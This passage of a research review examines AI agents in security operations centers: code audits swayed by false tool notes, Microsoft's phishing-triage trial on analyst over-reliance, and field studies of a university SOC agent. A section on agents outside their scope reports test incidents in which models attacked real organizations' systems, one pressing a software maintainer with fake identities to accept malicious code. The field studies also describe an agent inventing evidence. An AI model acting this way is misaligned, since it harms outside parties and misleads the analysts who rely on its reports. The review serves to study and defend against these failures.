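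The protocol measures something closer to what a customer needs than flag captures do, but Conde and colleagues did not compare its scores with results on live networks. The targets are public, so the models may have seen descriptions of their weaknesses in training. The protocol doesn't record whether an agent damaged anything. The direct evidence that flag scores mislead still comes from the Cybench comparison, which covered a handful of agents on one university's network.

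### Auditing code with another tool's notes

Testers with access to source code can look for weaknesses by reading it, often with help from static analysis, which examines code without running it. The study by Liu and Gao described earlier tested 11 model configurations on 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each pair containing a vulnerable function and its repaired version. A tool's false assurances misled the models more than its false alarms did, and its correct notes raised accuracy by only about two percentage points.

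The models could catch false assurances but usually didn't examine them, because an assurance that a check exists leads a model to look elsewhere. In its audits, one DeepSeek model disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When asked to check each claim separately, the same model refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances.

To compare models, Liu and Gao measured how far each kind of false note moved a model's verdicts toward what the note claimed:

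A = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)] − [P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)]

When A is positive, false assurances sway models toward their claim more than false alarms do. A averaged 0.16 across seven models tested after the researchers had fixed this measure. False assurances made "safe" verdicts about 11 percentage points more common, while false alarms made "vulnerable" verdicts about 6 points less common.

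The effect varied widely between models. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had the largest drop in detection, 19 points each. Kimi K2.6 was barely affected, mainly because it flagged almost everything as vulnerable, including 78% of the repaired functions. A model can also seem unaffected on one sample but not on another. Alibaba's qwen-plus lost one point on the first set of functions and 11 on a later one.

Changing the prompt did not reliably fix the problem. Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised one model's detection of vulnerable functions from 64% to 82% on the first sample, but only from 38% to 45% on new functions, and this smaller gain could be due to chance. The researchers wrote the false notes themselves and tested isolated functions with models from four Chinese vendors, so the size of the effect in a commercial audit is uncertain.

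A false "safe" verdict is more dangerous than a false alarm, for the same reason as in penetration testing. A developer can try to reproduce a reported vulnerability, but if the model wrongly accepts that a check exists, it never reports the function to the developer.

### Agents outside their permitted scope

The instructions in the ARTEMIS trial listed the permitted addresses and forbade testing any others. The researchers could stop an agent by killing its process, shutting down its machine or cutting its connection, and they saw no agent leave the permitted network. But in 2026, several agents entered or attacked outsiders' systems during tests of what models can do, not during commercial engagements.

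In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during tests, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. It added a fourth in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Each time, the model was told to retrieve a flag from a fictional target and that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the instructions listed which systems were in scope. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released products, which is normal in such tests.

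The models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was in scope because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional company. The model went ahead significantly less often when Anthropic reran parts of the test with added clues that the attack was unauthorized. Claude Mythos 5 kept calling its surroundings a simulation despite considerable evidence that they were real, and in reruns it stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated copy of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions about 30% of the time.

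Anthropic's first search for incidents also missed one, because the agentic search used to help find relevant transcripts overlooked a set of runs with internet access. The company later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe.

AISI's own case came from 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in ten of those runs. Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did it in one. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The activity went on for up to three days before general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff then stopped every run within an hour.

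AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the models' misuse filters, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise within its scope. In others, agents went out of bounds even though they had the instructions they needed to solve it as intended. AISI could not say in its report how far the agents believed they were in a fictional test. In October it published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which it describes as an examination of why Mythos 5 pursued the attack. Newer models are not necessarily safer. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

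A commercial test differs in that the customer agrees to a written scope and there is no flag to capture. But two of the conditions behind these incidents are likely to recur. A testing firm needs a model that will attack when asked, so it has a reason to remove safeguards. Two of the existing agents in the ARTEMIS trial were useless because they refused. A well-defended network may also offer no way in, and AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks push agents toward transgressive solutions.

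A written scope therefore needs technical enforcement. A network filter that allows traffic only to permitted addresses works even when the model misidentifies its target, and AISI is adding finer network controls to its own tests. Such a filter can't prevent damage inside the scope, where a heavy scan can overload a service or a test can alter a database. The earlier calculation about approval applies to those actions, and approval will often be worth the wait because a wrong action on a production database could do great harm.

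## Experiments on how analysts use an agent's verdicts

Having an agent propose verdicts for an analyst to accept or reject (level 2) protects a SOC only if the analyst rejects the wrong ones. The review rule in the theory section used c for the chance that a reviewer recognizes an attack the agent has judged harmless, and its examples assumed values of 0.5 and 0.8. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, measured this chance with professional analysts. Those who saw the agent's wrong verdict caught 54% of these attacks, while those who worked without the agent caught 83%.

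### Microsoft's phishing trial

Bono, who works at Microsoft, tested a Microsoft agent that triages emails employees have reported as suspicious. In normal use, the agent closes every email it judges harmless, and analysts see only the ones it judges malicious. Bono calls this close-without-review rule the resolve-benign protocol.

The emails came from reports by Microsoft employees. Experts labeled a random sample of 93 and found 11 malicious ones. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono had to plant mistakes. To fake a missed attack, he changed the agent's verdict on a phishing email to "not malicious" and attached an explanation suited to a harmless email of the same type. For example, a message impersonating Microsoft 365 got the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. He planted ten missed attacks this way, along with five false alarms.

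Bono randomly assigned 167 analysts from outside Microsoft to three groups.

- The 52 analysts in the Control arm triaged emails in random order with no help from the agent.
- The 56 in the Aware arm saw the agent's verdict on each email and could open a file containing its explanation. The emails it judged malicious came first.
- The 59 in the Blind arm had their emails in the same order as the Aware arm, but saw no verdicts and did not know that an agent had sorted the queue.

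Each analyst received 25 emails. The agent had judged 23 of them correctly, 19 harmless and 4 phishing, and the other two were a planted miss and a planted false alarm. Bono told the Aware arm that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and about 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. These figures matched the queue, where 4 of 5 and 19 of 20 were correct. Analysts earned four points for recognizing a phishing email and one for recognizing a harmless one. Those who completed the task in good faith received between $35 and $85, depending on speed and accuracy.

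The Aware analysts triaged all 25 emails. Bono then combined their decisions on the emails the agent had marked malicious with the agent's verdicts on the rest to calculate how the resolve-benign protocol would have performed.

| | Control | Aware, if the agent makes no mistakes | Aware, if the agent's precision and recall are 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails found per analyst minute, relative to Control | 1 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
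| Precision | 42% | 100% | 88% |
| Recall | 79% | 88% | 70% |
| F1 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.77 |

The trial's main results, 6.5 times as many phishing emails per minute and a 77% higher F1, are for an agent that makes no mistakes. Microsoft measured the agent's precision and recall at close to 80% on large internal samples, so the last column is nearer to normal use. In that column, F1 still rises by 48%, because analysts who never see most of the harmless emails can't raise false alarms about them. But recall falls from 79% to 70%, because out of every 100 phishing emails, the agent closes 20 before an analyst sees them and the analysts wrongly dismiss about ten of the others.

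After adjusting for the analysts' experience, Bono estimated that recall fell by four points, which could be due to chance. He also asked whether recall would stay close to that of manual triage, such as within three points, but the trial was too small to tell.

About 83% of the productivity gain came from analysts not having to read the emails the agent closed, and the rest came from its verdicts and explanations. The gain therefore shrinks as phishing becomes more common. If 20% of the emails were phishing instead of 11.8%, and the agent's precision and recall were both 80%, the Aware analysts would find 3.1 times as many phishing emails per minute as the Control analysts.

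### What a wrong verdict did

Each analyst saw one planted miss. About 26 of the 56 Aware analysts (46%) failed to catch it, compared with about 9 of the 52 Control analysts (17%). Because the groups were small, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 46 percentage points.

The verdicts also helped in some ways. Aware analysts correctly closed 86% of the harmless emails that the agent had judged harmless, compared with 65% for Control, and spent 53% more time on each malicious email.

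Bono concludes that analysts were not rubber-stamping the agent's "malicious" verdicts, because 54% of the Aware arm accepted the planted false alarm and 48% of Control made the same mistake unprompted. The six-point difference could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with an effect of 20 points or more. The Control result shows that these emails looked suspicious anyway, so there were fewer analysts whom a wrong verdict could mislead.

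The order of the queue may cause part of the damage from planted misses. Aware analysts saw the planted miss among their last 20 emails, the other 19 of which were harmless, while Control analysts saw it at a random point. The Blind arm had the sorted queue without the verdicts, so it could separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono reports catch rates only for the Aware and Control arms.

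The planted mistakes also differ from real ones. The agent had recognized all ten of these phishing emails, so they were probably easier than the ones it misses in practice, and analysts working alone might catch fewer than 83% of those. On the other hand, an explanation an agent writes for its own mistake may be more convincing than one borrowed from another email.

### Closing emails unseen

Bono infers from these results that analysts should not see the emails the agent judges harmless. He argues that analysts usually agree with the agent, so having them read these emails gives minimal protection.

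The experiment compares analysts who see the agent's verdict with analysts who don't. Those who saw it (the Aware group) caught 54% of the planted misses. Under the resolve-benign protocol, nobody reads the emails the agent marks benign, so none of its misses are caught. If the agent's recall is 80%, having analysts read every email with the verdicts visible would raise overall recall from 70% to about 81%.

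Catching more phishing emails takes analyst time. Aware analysts spent about 1.8 minutes on each harmless email. (Bono labels his times as seconds, but they are consistent only as minutes, which puts the whole queue at about 50 minutes.) If 11.8% of reported emails are phishing and the agent has its usual accuracy, about one in 37 of the emails it closes would be phishing. An analyst would then spend about two hours reading closed emails for each extra phishing email caught. Some SOCs would reasonably decline to do this, for example if another tool would block the malicious link anyway, but others would gladly do it because a missed email could give an intruder a password.

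The same rule would be much riskier with a weaker agent. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, about a third of Gemini 4's closures in the first run were wrong. Reviewing such closures would save money if a missed attack cost more than about $100, even if reviewers caught only 54% of the wrong ones.

### Hiding the verdict

A SOC can also have analysts review closed emails without showing them what the agent decided. If these reviewers performed like Control, they would catch 83% of the agent's misses, raising overall recall to about 87%. They would also produce many more false alarms than the Aware arm, since Control called 35% of the harmless emails malicious, compared with 14% in that arm.

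The table below applies the review rule to both options. It shows how much a missed attack must cost before reviewing the agent's closures saves money, at $10 per review. The last two columns also count $50 for every harmless item that a reviewer wrongly reopens.

| Setting | Verdict shown | Verdict hidden | Verdict shown, counting needless investigations | Verdict hidden, counting needless investigations |
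|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier worked example, 1 attack in 883 closed alerts | $16,400 | $10,600 | $27,800 | $29,200 |
| Microsoft's agent, 1 phishing email in 37 closed | $690 | $450 | $1,160 | $1,210 |

If reviews are the only cost counted, hiding the verdict lowers the break-even loss by about a third. Counting needless investigations as well removes this advantage at the break-even loss, but not far above it the extra attacks caught outweigh the extra false alarms. In the worked example, closing alerts without review is cheapest if a missed attack costs less than $27,800, showing the verdict is cheapest from there to about $32,000, and hiding it is cheapest above that. For Microsoft's agent, showing the verdict is cheapest only between about $1,160 and $1,300.

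On these numbers, level 2 is hard to justify for closures. If a missed attack would do little harm, nobody needs to read the closed email, and if it would do serious harm, the reader should judge the email without seeing the verdict. This conclusion depends heavily on Control's false-alarm rate, which the scoring probably inflated by rewarding a correct "malicious" four times as much as a correct "harmless". A lower false-alarm rate without the verdict would strengthen the case for hiding it. But reviewers who know they are reading closures, where one email in 883 is an attack, would probably be less alert than Control analysts, for whom one email in five was phishing.

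### Whether deferring was a mistake

Many of the 26 Aware analysts who missed the attack over-relied on the agent, in the sense that they would have found its verdict wrong if they had checked, since most Control analysts recognized the same emails as phishing. But analysts can't tell which verdicts are wrong before checking, and Bono had told the Aware analysts that 95% of the "not malicious" verdicts were right.

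Deferring was the sensible default under his scoring. Accepting a "not malicious" verdict without reading the email earned 0.95 points on average, while rejecting it earned 0.2 (four points, 5% of the time). Calling an email malicious scored better on average only if the chance of phishing was above 20%. To raise their estimate from 5% to 20%, an analyst needed evidence at least 4.75 times as likely to appear in a phishing email as in a harmless one. A Control analyst who guessed that one email in five was phishing would have needed only slight evidence.

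Signal detection theory offers a way to check whether the analysts became less perceptive or only harder to persuade. Its measure of how well people tell two things apart is

d′ = z(share of attacks caught) − z(share of harmless items flagged),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. On the emails that the agent judged harmless, d′ was about 1.34 for Control and 1.18 for the Aware arm. The Aware analysts were therefore nearly as good at telling phishing from harmless email, and most of the change was in how much evidence they demanded. This is a rough calculation from group averages, and the small remaining difference could be chance or a real loss of attention.

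A SOC's costs differ from those in Bono's scoring. If a needless investigation costs $50 and a missed phishing email costs $5,000, an analyst should escalate whenever the chance of an attack is above about 1%. The analyst should therefore escalate an email even if the agent's benign verdict has only a 5% chance of being wrong, and one who behaved as the Aware arm did would be relying on the agent too much. Telling analysts how often the agent is right, without telling them what its errors cost, can encourage this overreliance.

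Analysts can also err by treating the agent's verdict as an independent second opinion. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who ignore the overlap between their own evidence and an AI's, and finds that they can decide worse with AI assistance than without it. Suppose 80% of reported emails are harmless, and a reassuring sender address raises the probability that an email is harmless to 95%. An analyst who counts the address twice, once directly and once through the agent's verdict, will put the probability at almost 99%, and so estimate the risk at less than a quarter of its true value.

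### The Dropzone study

Because Bono planted mistakes, he could observe how analysts respond to a wrong verdict. The other large trial of a SOC agent is *Beyond the Hype* (2025) by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes security practices for cloud computing. It tested an agent sold by Dropzone AI, which commissioned the study, according to the company's *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents*. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) states in its press release that Dropzone had no influence on the research.

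In July and August 2025, CSA randomly assigned 148 people with varying experience of SOC work and incident response to investigate two escalated alerts with either the agent or conventional tools. One alert concerned unauthorized access to a storage bucket in Amazon's cloud, and the other concerned failed logins that suggested someone was trying stolen passwords.

In Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025), people with the agent took an average of 58 minutes on the storage alert, 45% less than the manual group's 105. On the login alert they took 30 minutes, 61% less than the manual group's 78. On the storage alert, 97% of the agent group correctly judged that the case needed further action, compared with 68% of the manual group. On the login alert, the figures were 85% and 63%.

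CSA describes this as 22–29% greater accuracy, although the gaps are in percentage points. Its press release gives the smaller gain for the first alert and the larger for the second, but its article gives the reverse. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* reports 86% and 81% accuracy for the manual group, which would reduce the gains to 11 and 4 points. Dropzone's account agrees with CSA's article.

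The agent was probably right about both alerts. CSA's report, as Virtualization Review quotes it, concerned alerts "where humans are needed to validate a malicious finding", and neither CSA's article nor its press release mentions any error by the agent. If the agent was right, an analyst who always agreed with it would have scored 100%. The study therefore measures how much correct help benefits an analyst and provides no evidence about what happens when the agent is wrong. It may also have recorded some disuse, because if the agent was right about the login alert, the 15% of its users who answered wrongly had overruled or misread it.

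Virtualization Review also reports that both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, and interprets this as a sign that over-reliance did not drive the results. Similar confidence can't rule out over-reliance, because someone who accepts a wrong verdict may feel just as confident as someone who accepts a right one, and the analysts probably saw no wrong verdicts.

CSA also checked each investigation against seven criteria from expert model answers. Between the first alert and the second, completeness fell by 29% in the manual group and 16% in the agent group, which CSA attributes to fatigue. The manual group's written steps became 27% shorter, while the agent group's became 7% longer. Two alerts are too few to measure fatigue, and the alerts differed, so the second may have needed less writing. The checklist does measure completeness, which a verdict alone would not show, since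 an analyst can reach the right verdict after skipping half the investigation.

Of those who used the agent, 94% said they viewed AI more positively afterwards. Microsoft's earlier trials give reason to discount such impressions. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) tested a chat assistant on four tasks: summarizing an incident, analyzing a script, writing a report and planning a response. Edelman (2024) reported that 149 novices hired through the freelance site Upwork were 44% more accurate on multiple-choice questions and 26% faster with Copilot. They thought it had saved them 38 minutes, but the estimated saving was about five.

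Professionals gained less from Copilot. Microsoft's *The AI-powered CISO* reports that security professionals were 7% more accurate and 22% faster with the tool, and that 97% would use it again. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) describes similar, later trials on troubleshooting sign-ins and managing devices. The assistants tested are now two years old, and they answered questions instead of investigating alerts on their own.

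### Confident wording

Researchers have also varied how an assistant presents its advice, usually with few participants or with people who are not analysts. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) had 34 people classify emails as phishing or legitimate and 24 people classify samples of network traffic as normal or an intrusion. Each person did half the task alone and half with a language model they could question. None were professional analysts, but everyone in the network group had some background in security research or study.

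People working with the model had higher F1 scores than people alone or the model alone. In the network task, GPT-4 caught 50% of intrusions, people alone caught 59%, and people with GPT-4 caught 75%. Participants in this task worked alone before working with GPT-4, so practice may explain part of the gain.

Across both tasks, participants replaced a wrong answer with the model's correct one in 28 cases, kept a wrong answer despite correct advice in 14, and gave up a correct answer for the model's wrong one in eight. This net gain depends on the model usually being right. In the network task, GPT-4 was wrong in about 6 of 48 exchanges, and participants gave up a correct answer in five cases. If those five cases were among the six or so exchanges where GPT-4 was wrong, participants dropped the right answer almost every time it gave them a wrong one.

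In the email task, the odds that people followed the model's advice were about five times as high when its wording was definite ("This is a phishing email") as when it was hedged. People also accepted wrong advice more readily when it sounded confident. A SOC could reduce this risk by checking how often an agent's confident verdicts are right and removing confident wording that its record does not support.

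Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, observed the same effect in a simulated SOC, where participants triaged a sequence of alerts with an assistant that was sometimes wrong. Some participants came to accept its recommendations almost automatically and decided faster as the session went on. Others grew suspicious after an early mistake and kept overriding it even when it was right. This would make an agent's first weeks in a SOC unusually important, but the evidence is thin. The paper doesn't report how many people took part, and not all of them were SOC analysts. Everyone also saw the same alerts in the same order, so nobody met a mistake earlier than anyone else, and the difference must come partly from the participants themselves.

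### Explanations

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four styles of explaining a recommendation. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each triaged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style.

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar only | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
| Two or three sentences of reasoning | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
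| What would have changed the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| Confidence bar, with reasoning on request | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

One explanation in the third style was that the alert would have had a lower priority if the source address had not been on a list of known threats. This style took the longest and was the most tiring, but analysts liked being able to compare the assistant's logic with their own. The written reasoning was quickest to read, and novices tended to trust it too much.

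Each percentage covers only 96 decisions, and every condition included an explanation. Rajhans also reports overall accuracy but not accuracy on the alerts the assistant got wrong. An explanation that made people agree with the assistant more often would raise overall accuracy when the assistant was usually right, even if it made them worse at noticing mistakes. Rajhans, who works at the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, calls the guidelines preliminary.

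*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) describes an experiment in which 752 people had relevant information that the AI lacked. Showing them the AI's reasoning, whether brief or long, made them agree with it more and use their own information less. The participants were not triaging alerts, but outside knowledge is often an analyst's main contribution in a SOC, as it was with the university's tunnel alerts. A persuasive explanation of why a tunnel looked like an intrusion might have kept some of those analysts from closing the alerts.

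Analysts say they want explanations. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 248 SOC professionals and interviews with 24. Participants said they would accept less accurate output if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. The study did not measure their actual decisions, but this stated preference points to the same risk.

Liu and Gao, summarizing earlier research, note that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the task alone. This may explain why wrong "not malicious" verdicts did more damage than wrong "malicious" ones in the phishing trial. An explanation for a "malicious" verdict can point to a link, which the analyst can inspect in seconds. One of Bono's example explanations for a "not malicious" verdict is that "no suspicious requests or attachments were present in the email".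 The analyst can check that only by reading the whole email, which is the original task.

### Who takes part, and how to reduce over-reliance

Experiments with people who have no stake in the task may exaggerate over-reliance. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to favor a machine's answer over contrary evidence, and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they knew little about. The four that found no bias all tested domain experts on tasks from their own work. Three other studies with experts and realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of bias.

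*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found a similar gap on an identification task. When an AI gave wrong advice on easy cases, an estimated 8% of cadets at the US military academy followed it, compared with 18% of the general public. The phishing trial shows that professional experience does not remove the problem. Its participants were security analysts paid to work on real emails, and a wrong verdict still raised their miss rate from 17% to 46%. However, the queue was artificial and no real mailbox was at risk.

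*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra work, or when they already had a favorable view of AI. In many SOCs, an analyst can close an alert with one click but has to write a justification to escalate it, so agreeing with a "harmless" verdict takes less work than disagreeing. Requiring the same amount of writing for both decisions would remove this incentive to agree.

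Another remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer, which Liu and Gao list among the methods that reduce over-reliance. Analysts would record a verdict on an alert, then see the agent's and could revise their own. This might keep the catch rate close to that of analysts who never see the agent's verdict, while helping them correct some false alarms. It saves no reading time, so it suits alerts where a miss would do serious harm. Bono's trial did not test this method.

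None of these experiments compared senior and junior analysts on the same wrong verdicts under time pressure. Thurner and colleagues propose such an experiment, which would also vary the agent's reasoning, source citations and confidence indicators. Until someone runs it, a SOC could plant known attacks among the alerts its agent has closed and count how many its reviewers catch.

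## Field studies inside working operations centers

Field studies follow analysts as they work on real alerts. They can show which parts of an agent's work analysts accept and roughly how much time the agent saves. They rarely have ground truth, because no one checks the analyst's verdict on most tickets, and a missed attack looks the same in the records as a correct closure.

### An agent that two researchers built for their own shifts

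Banstola and colleagues did the most detailed field study, at the university SOC with the tunnel alerts. The two researchers who worked shifts there, both doctoral students, tried early versions of their agent on their own tickets, then offered it to other analysts for the last four months of the study. The agent ran on a machine inside the SOC, mostly with GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters. An analyst gave it a ticket number, and it investigated and drafted a closing report in the SOC's usual format.

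Managers let only analysts with at least six months' experience use the agent, hoping they would notice wrong output. Use was voluntary. Six analysts ran 108 tickets through the agent between late April and the end of July 2026, and three of them ran 100 of those tickets.

The researchers compared each draft with the report the analyst eventually filed. Analysts kept some or all of the draft's text in 98 tickets (91%), its verdict in 72 (67%) and its recommendation in 74 (69%). The last figure overstates how often analysts accepted a proposed action, because drafts with a benign verdict proposed no action to strike out. In the other 70 drafts, analysts kept the recommendation in 36 and replaced it with "no action" in 34. They never added a stronger action than the agent had proposed. Most of those who struck out the recommendation still filed nearly all of the agent's evidence, so they were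 delegating evidence gathering (level 1) more fully than the decision.

### What the screenshots changed

Analysts ran only three tickets through the agent in the first four weeks. Its drafts gave lookup results as text, such as a statement that a reputation service had flagged an address. The text was correct, but analysts did not accept it, and one insisted on repeating every query by hand. Analysts had always attached screenshots of lookups to their own reports, so the researchers added a program that opened the web page behind each lookup and saved a screenshot.

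The share of the SOC's tickets that went through the agent then rose from 1.4% in the first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four. In 90% of the later tickets, analysts kept at least some of the agent's screenshots. The screenshots let an analyst check the result of a lookup at a glance, because a text-only model can invent the result but cannot produce a picture of the page.

A screenshot proves that a result is real, but not that the agent searched in the right place. In one ticket, an analyst saw a screenshot of an empty search and pointed out that the agent had looked at only one type of log. An analyst who knew the logs less well might have taken the empty result as a sign that nothing was wrong, as the agents in ALERT-BENCH did.

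Screenshots also can't explain all of the increase. Over the same weeks, analysts became used to the agent and wrote their own instructions for it, and in July the researchers added a new default layout for its reports. The researchers used a score based on shared words to measure how much of each draft analysts kept. A report written from scratch still scores about 50%. The median was 69.8% with the original instructions, 94.2% with the new layout and 98.2% with analysts' own instructions. The new layout didn't change the agent's reasoning or tools, so the score partly measures whether a report looks the way the analyst wants.

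The screenshots did not cover everything in a draft. In one tunnel ticket, the agent invented a suspicious subdomain that fitted the pattern in the alert but appeared neither there nor in any lookup. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the name had come from. Such questions were rare, since analysts sent the agent a follow-up message in only 17 of the 108 tickets.

### The verdicts that analysts changed

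The published counts work out to this comparison of the agent's drafts with the analysts' final verdicts:

| Agent's draft | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |
| Total | 71 | 13 | 24 | 108 |

When the agent gave a definite verdict, analysts agreed with it in 60 of 68 tickets (88%). Most of the analysts' changes were to drafts that the agent had marked uncertain.

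Analysts accepted all 38 benign drafts, so there were no disagreements to investigate for attacks the agent had wrongly judged harmless. The agent may have been right every time. But in Bono's trial with planted errors, analysts overturned only 54% of wrong benign verdicts. If the analysts here would have overturned wrong verdicts at the same rate, their accepting all 38 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 14% of the drafts being wrong.

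Most of the uncertain drafts that analysts closed as benign were the tunnel alerts described earlier. One such alert includes a warning that a known hacking group uses these tunnels to control compromised machines. Analysts know that students often run the tunnels, so "benign" is the right guess for nearly every one, but this base rate does not help them distinguish one tunnel from another. An intruder who opened a tunnel from a student's laptop would set off the same alert, and an analyst relying on the base rate would close it.

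If a SOC added this fact to the agent's instructions, most of the uncertain verdicts would disappear, but the agent would then make the same assumption about every tunnel, including an intruder's. The analysts also disagreed, and one told the agent to change its report to recommend blocking the tunnel service.

In 26 tickets, the analyst removed the agent's statement of uncertainty and filed a benign verdict. Later readers of these tickets see the evidence and a firm conclusion, but not the agent's uncertainty. A SOC can reduce its review work by checking doubtful closures first, but to do so it needs to store the agent's original verdict separately from the report.

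In seven tickets, the agent's verdict was malicious and the analyst's was benign. Banstola and colleagues count one of these as a clear error by the agent. A Windows machine had contacted a harmless website that shows visitors their IP address. The detection rule fires on such visits because some password-stealing programs also make them, and the alert linked to a sample of one such program as background reading. The agent reported the sample as if it had been found on the machine, although the agent's own searches had found no matching activity there.

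The researchers describe the other six as judgment calls. Five depended on how much weight to give a clean reputation for the outside address when the traffic matched a rule for malicious activity. In four of those, the firewall had already dropped the traffic, so the analysts saw nothing left to do and closed the ticket as benign. The supercomputing center's researchers would probably have classified at least some of that traffic as failed attack attempts. "Benign" in these tickets can therefore mean that the alert needs no action, even if someone attempted an attack.

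The agent's developers judged these conflicts themselves, without an independent analyst. All seven were possible false alarms, because the agent never called a ticket benign that an analyst called malicious.

### When analysts had only a chatbot

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked at eSentire, a company that monitors other organizations' systems. In this earlier study, analysts chose what to ask the model, whereas the university's agent drafted a verdict for every ticket. They volunteered for the trial and used the model through a web page. The model had no access to the internet or to the operations center's systems.

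About 31% of the queries were about commands, typically asking what a command found in the logs would do. Another 22% asked for help with writing, and 11% were about code, scripts or search patterns. Three researchers classified the queries after checking on a sample that they agreed with one another.

Only about 4% of queries asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues interpret this as a preference for evidence over recommendations. *AI cybersecurity study* (2025), a news release from CSIRO, the Australian science agency whose researchers worked on the study, gives the same interpretation. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites the result as a sign that language models are most valuable as part of analysts' own reasoning.

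The analysts had other reasons not to ask the model for verdicts. It could not search the logs, and company rules prohibited them from giving it confidential data. Analysts have little reason to ask whether there has been an intrusion if they can paste in only one command and don't know whether the model has seen anything similar on the customer's network. At the university, where the agent could search the logs, analysts accepted two-thirds of its verdicts. The 4% is therefore weak evidence about what analysts would delegate to a tool with better access to the data.

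The model could also influence a decision without being asked for one. When an analyst asked what a command did, GPT-4's answer often included suspicious behavior and the command's inferred purpose. Such an answer is in effect a verdict, even though the query counts as a request for information.

Use grew over the trial from fewer than 10 queries a day to more than 30, but a few analysts sent most of the queries. One sent about 600, while 34 of the 45 were in the low-use group. The ranking of the main tasks stayed the same when the researchers left out the heaviest users. Thirteen analysts stopped using the model within two months. Most of them showed no sign of frustration, but one stopped after two wrong answers in a row and another after the model refused a request. Two other analysts got apparent errors but kept using the model for months.

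The study did not measure whether GPT-4's answers were correct or whether analysts decided faster or better with them. The researchers removed 32 queries to which the model could give no meaningful response, so the data set slightly understates the model's failures. Ndichu and colleagues grade the study as unreplicated evidence from a single organization. CSIRO says the next phase will use two years of data and compare the logs with analysts' own accounts.

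### How much time the tools save

Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou tested an early version of the university agent before other analysts used it (*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*). The two doctoral students worked each of eight real tickets twice, once by hand and once with the agent, and alternated which came first. They report that the agent cut the time by about 40%, but the total fell from 105 minutes to 68, a saving of 36%.

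The agent saved 56% on the four tickets that the students did by hand first. It saved only 4% on the four where the agent went first, because the students already knew the answer when they repeated the work by hand. Alternating the order should cancel this advantage on average, but not reliably with only eight tickets. The students also acknowledge that they built the agent.

Another of their tickets shows how analysts spend time supervising the agent. An alert reported a possible attack on a web server's database. The agent agreed, citing the detection rule and the outside address's bad reputation, and recommended isolating the server. The analyst told it to check the traffic, which was a request for an image with the word "Reverse" in its file name. The agent then changed its verdict to a likely false alarm. Following its first recommendation could have taken a working server offline, and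 the agent corrected the error only because the analyst knew to ask about the traffic.

For the 108 later tickets, Banstola and colleagues estimate a saving of 30% to 50%. They measured the time from loading a ticket into the agent to closing it, but had no record of when analysts started tickets by hand. They relied on what the three main users remembered:

| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with the agent | Analyst's estimate by hand |
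|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10–20 minutes |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | 15 minutes, up to an hour for unfamiliar tickets |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes for routine tickets, 20–30 for complex ones |

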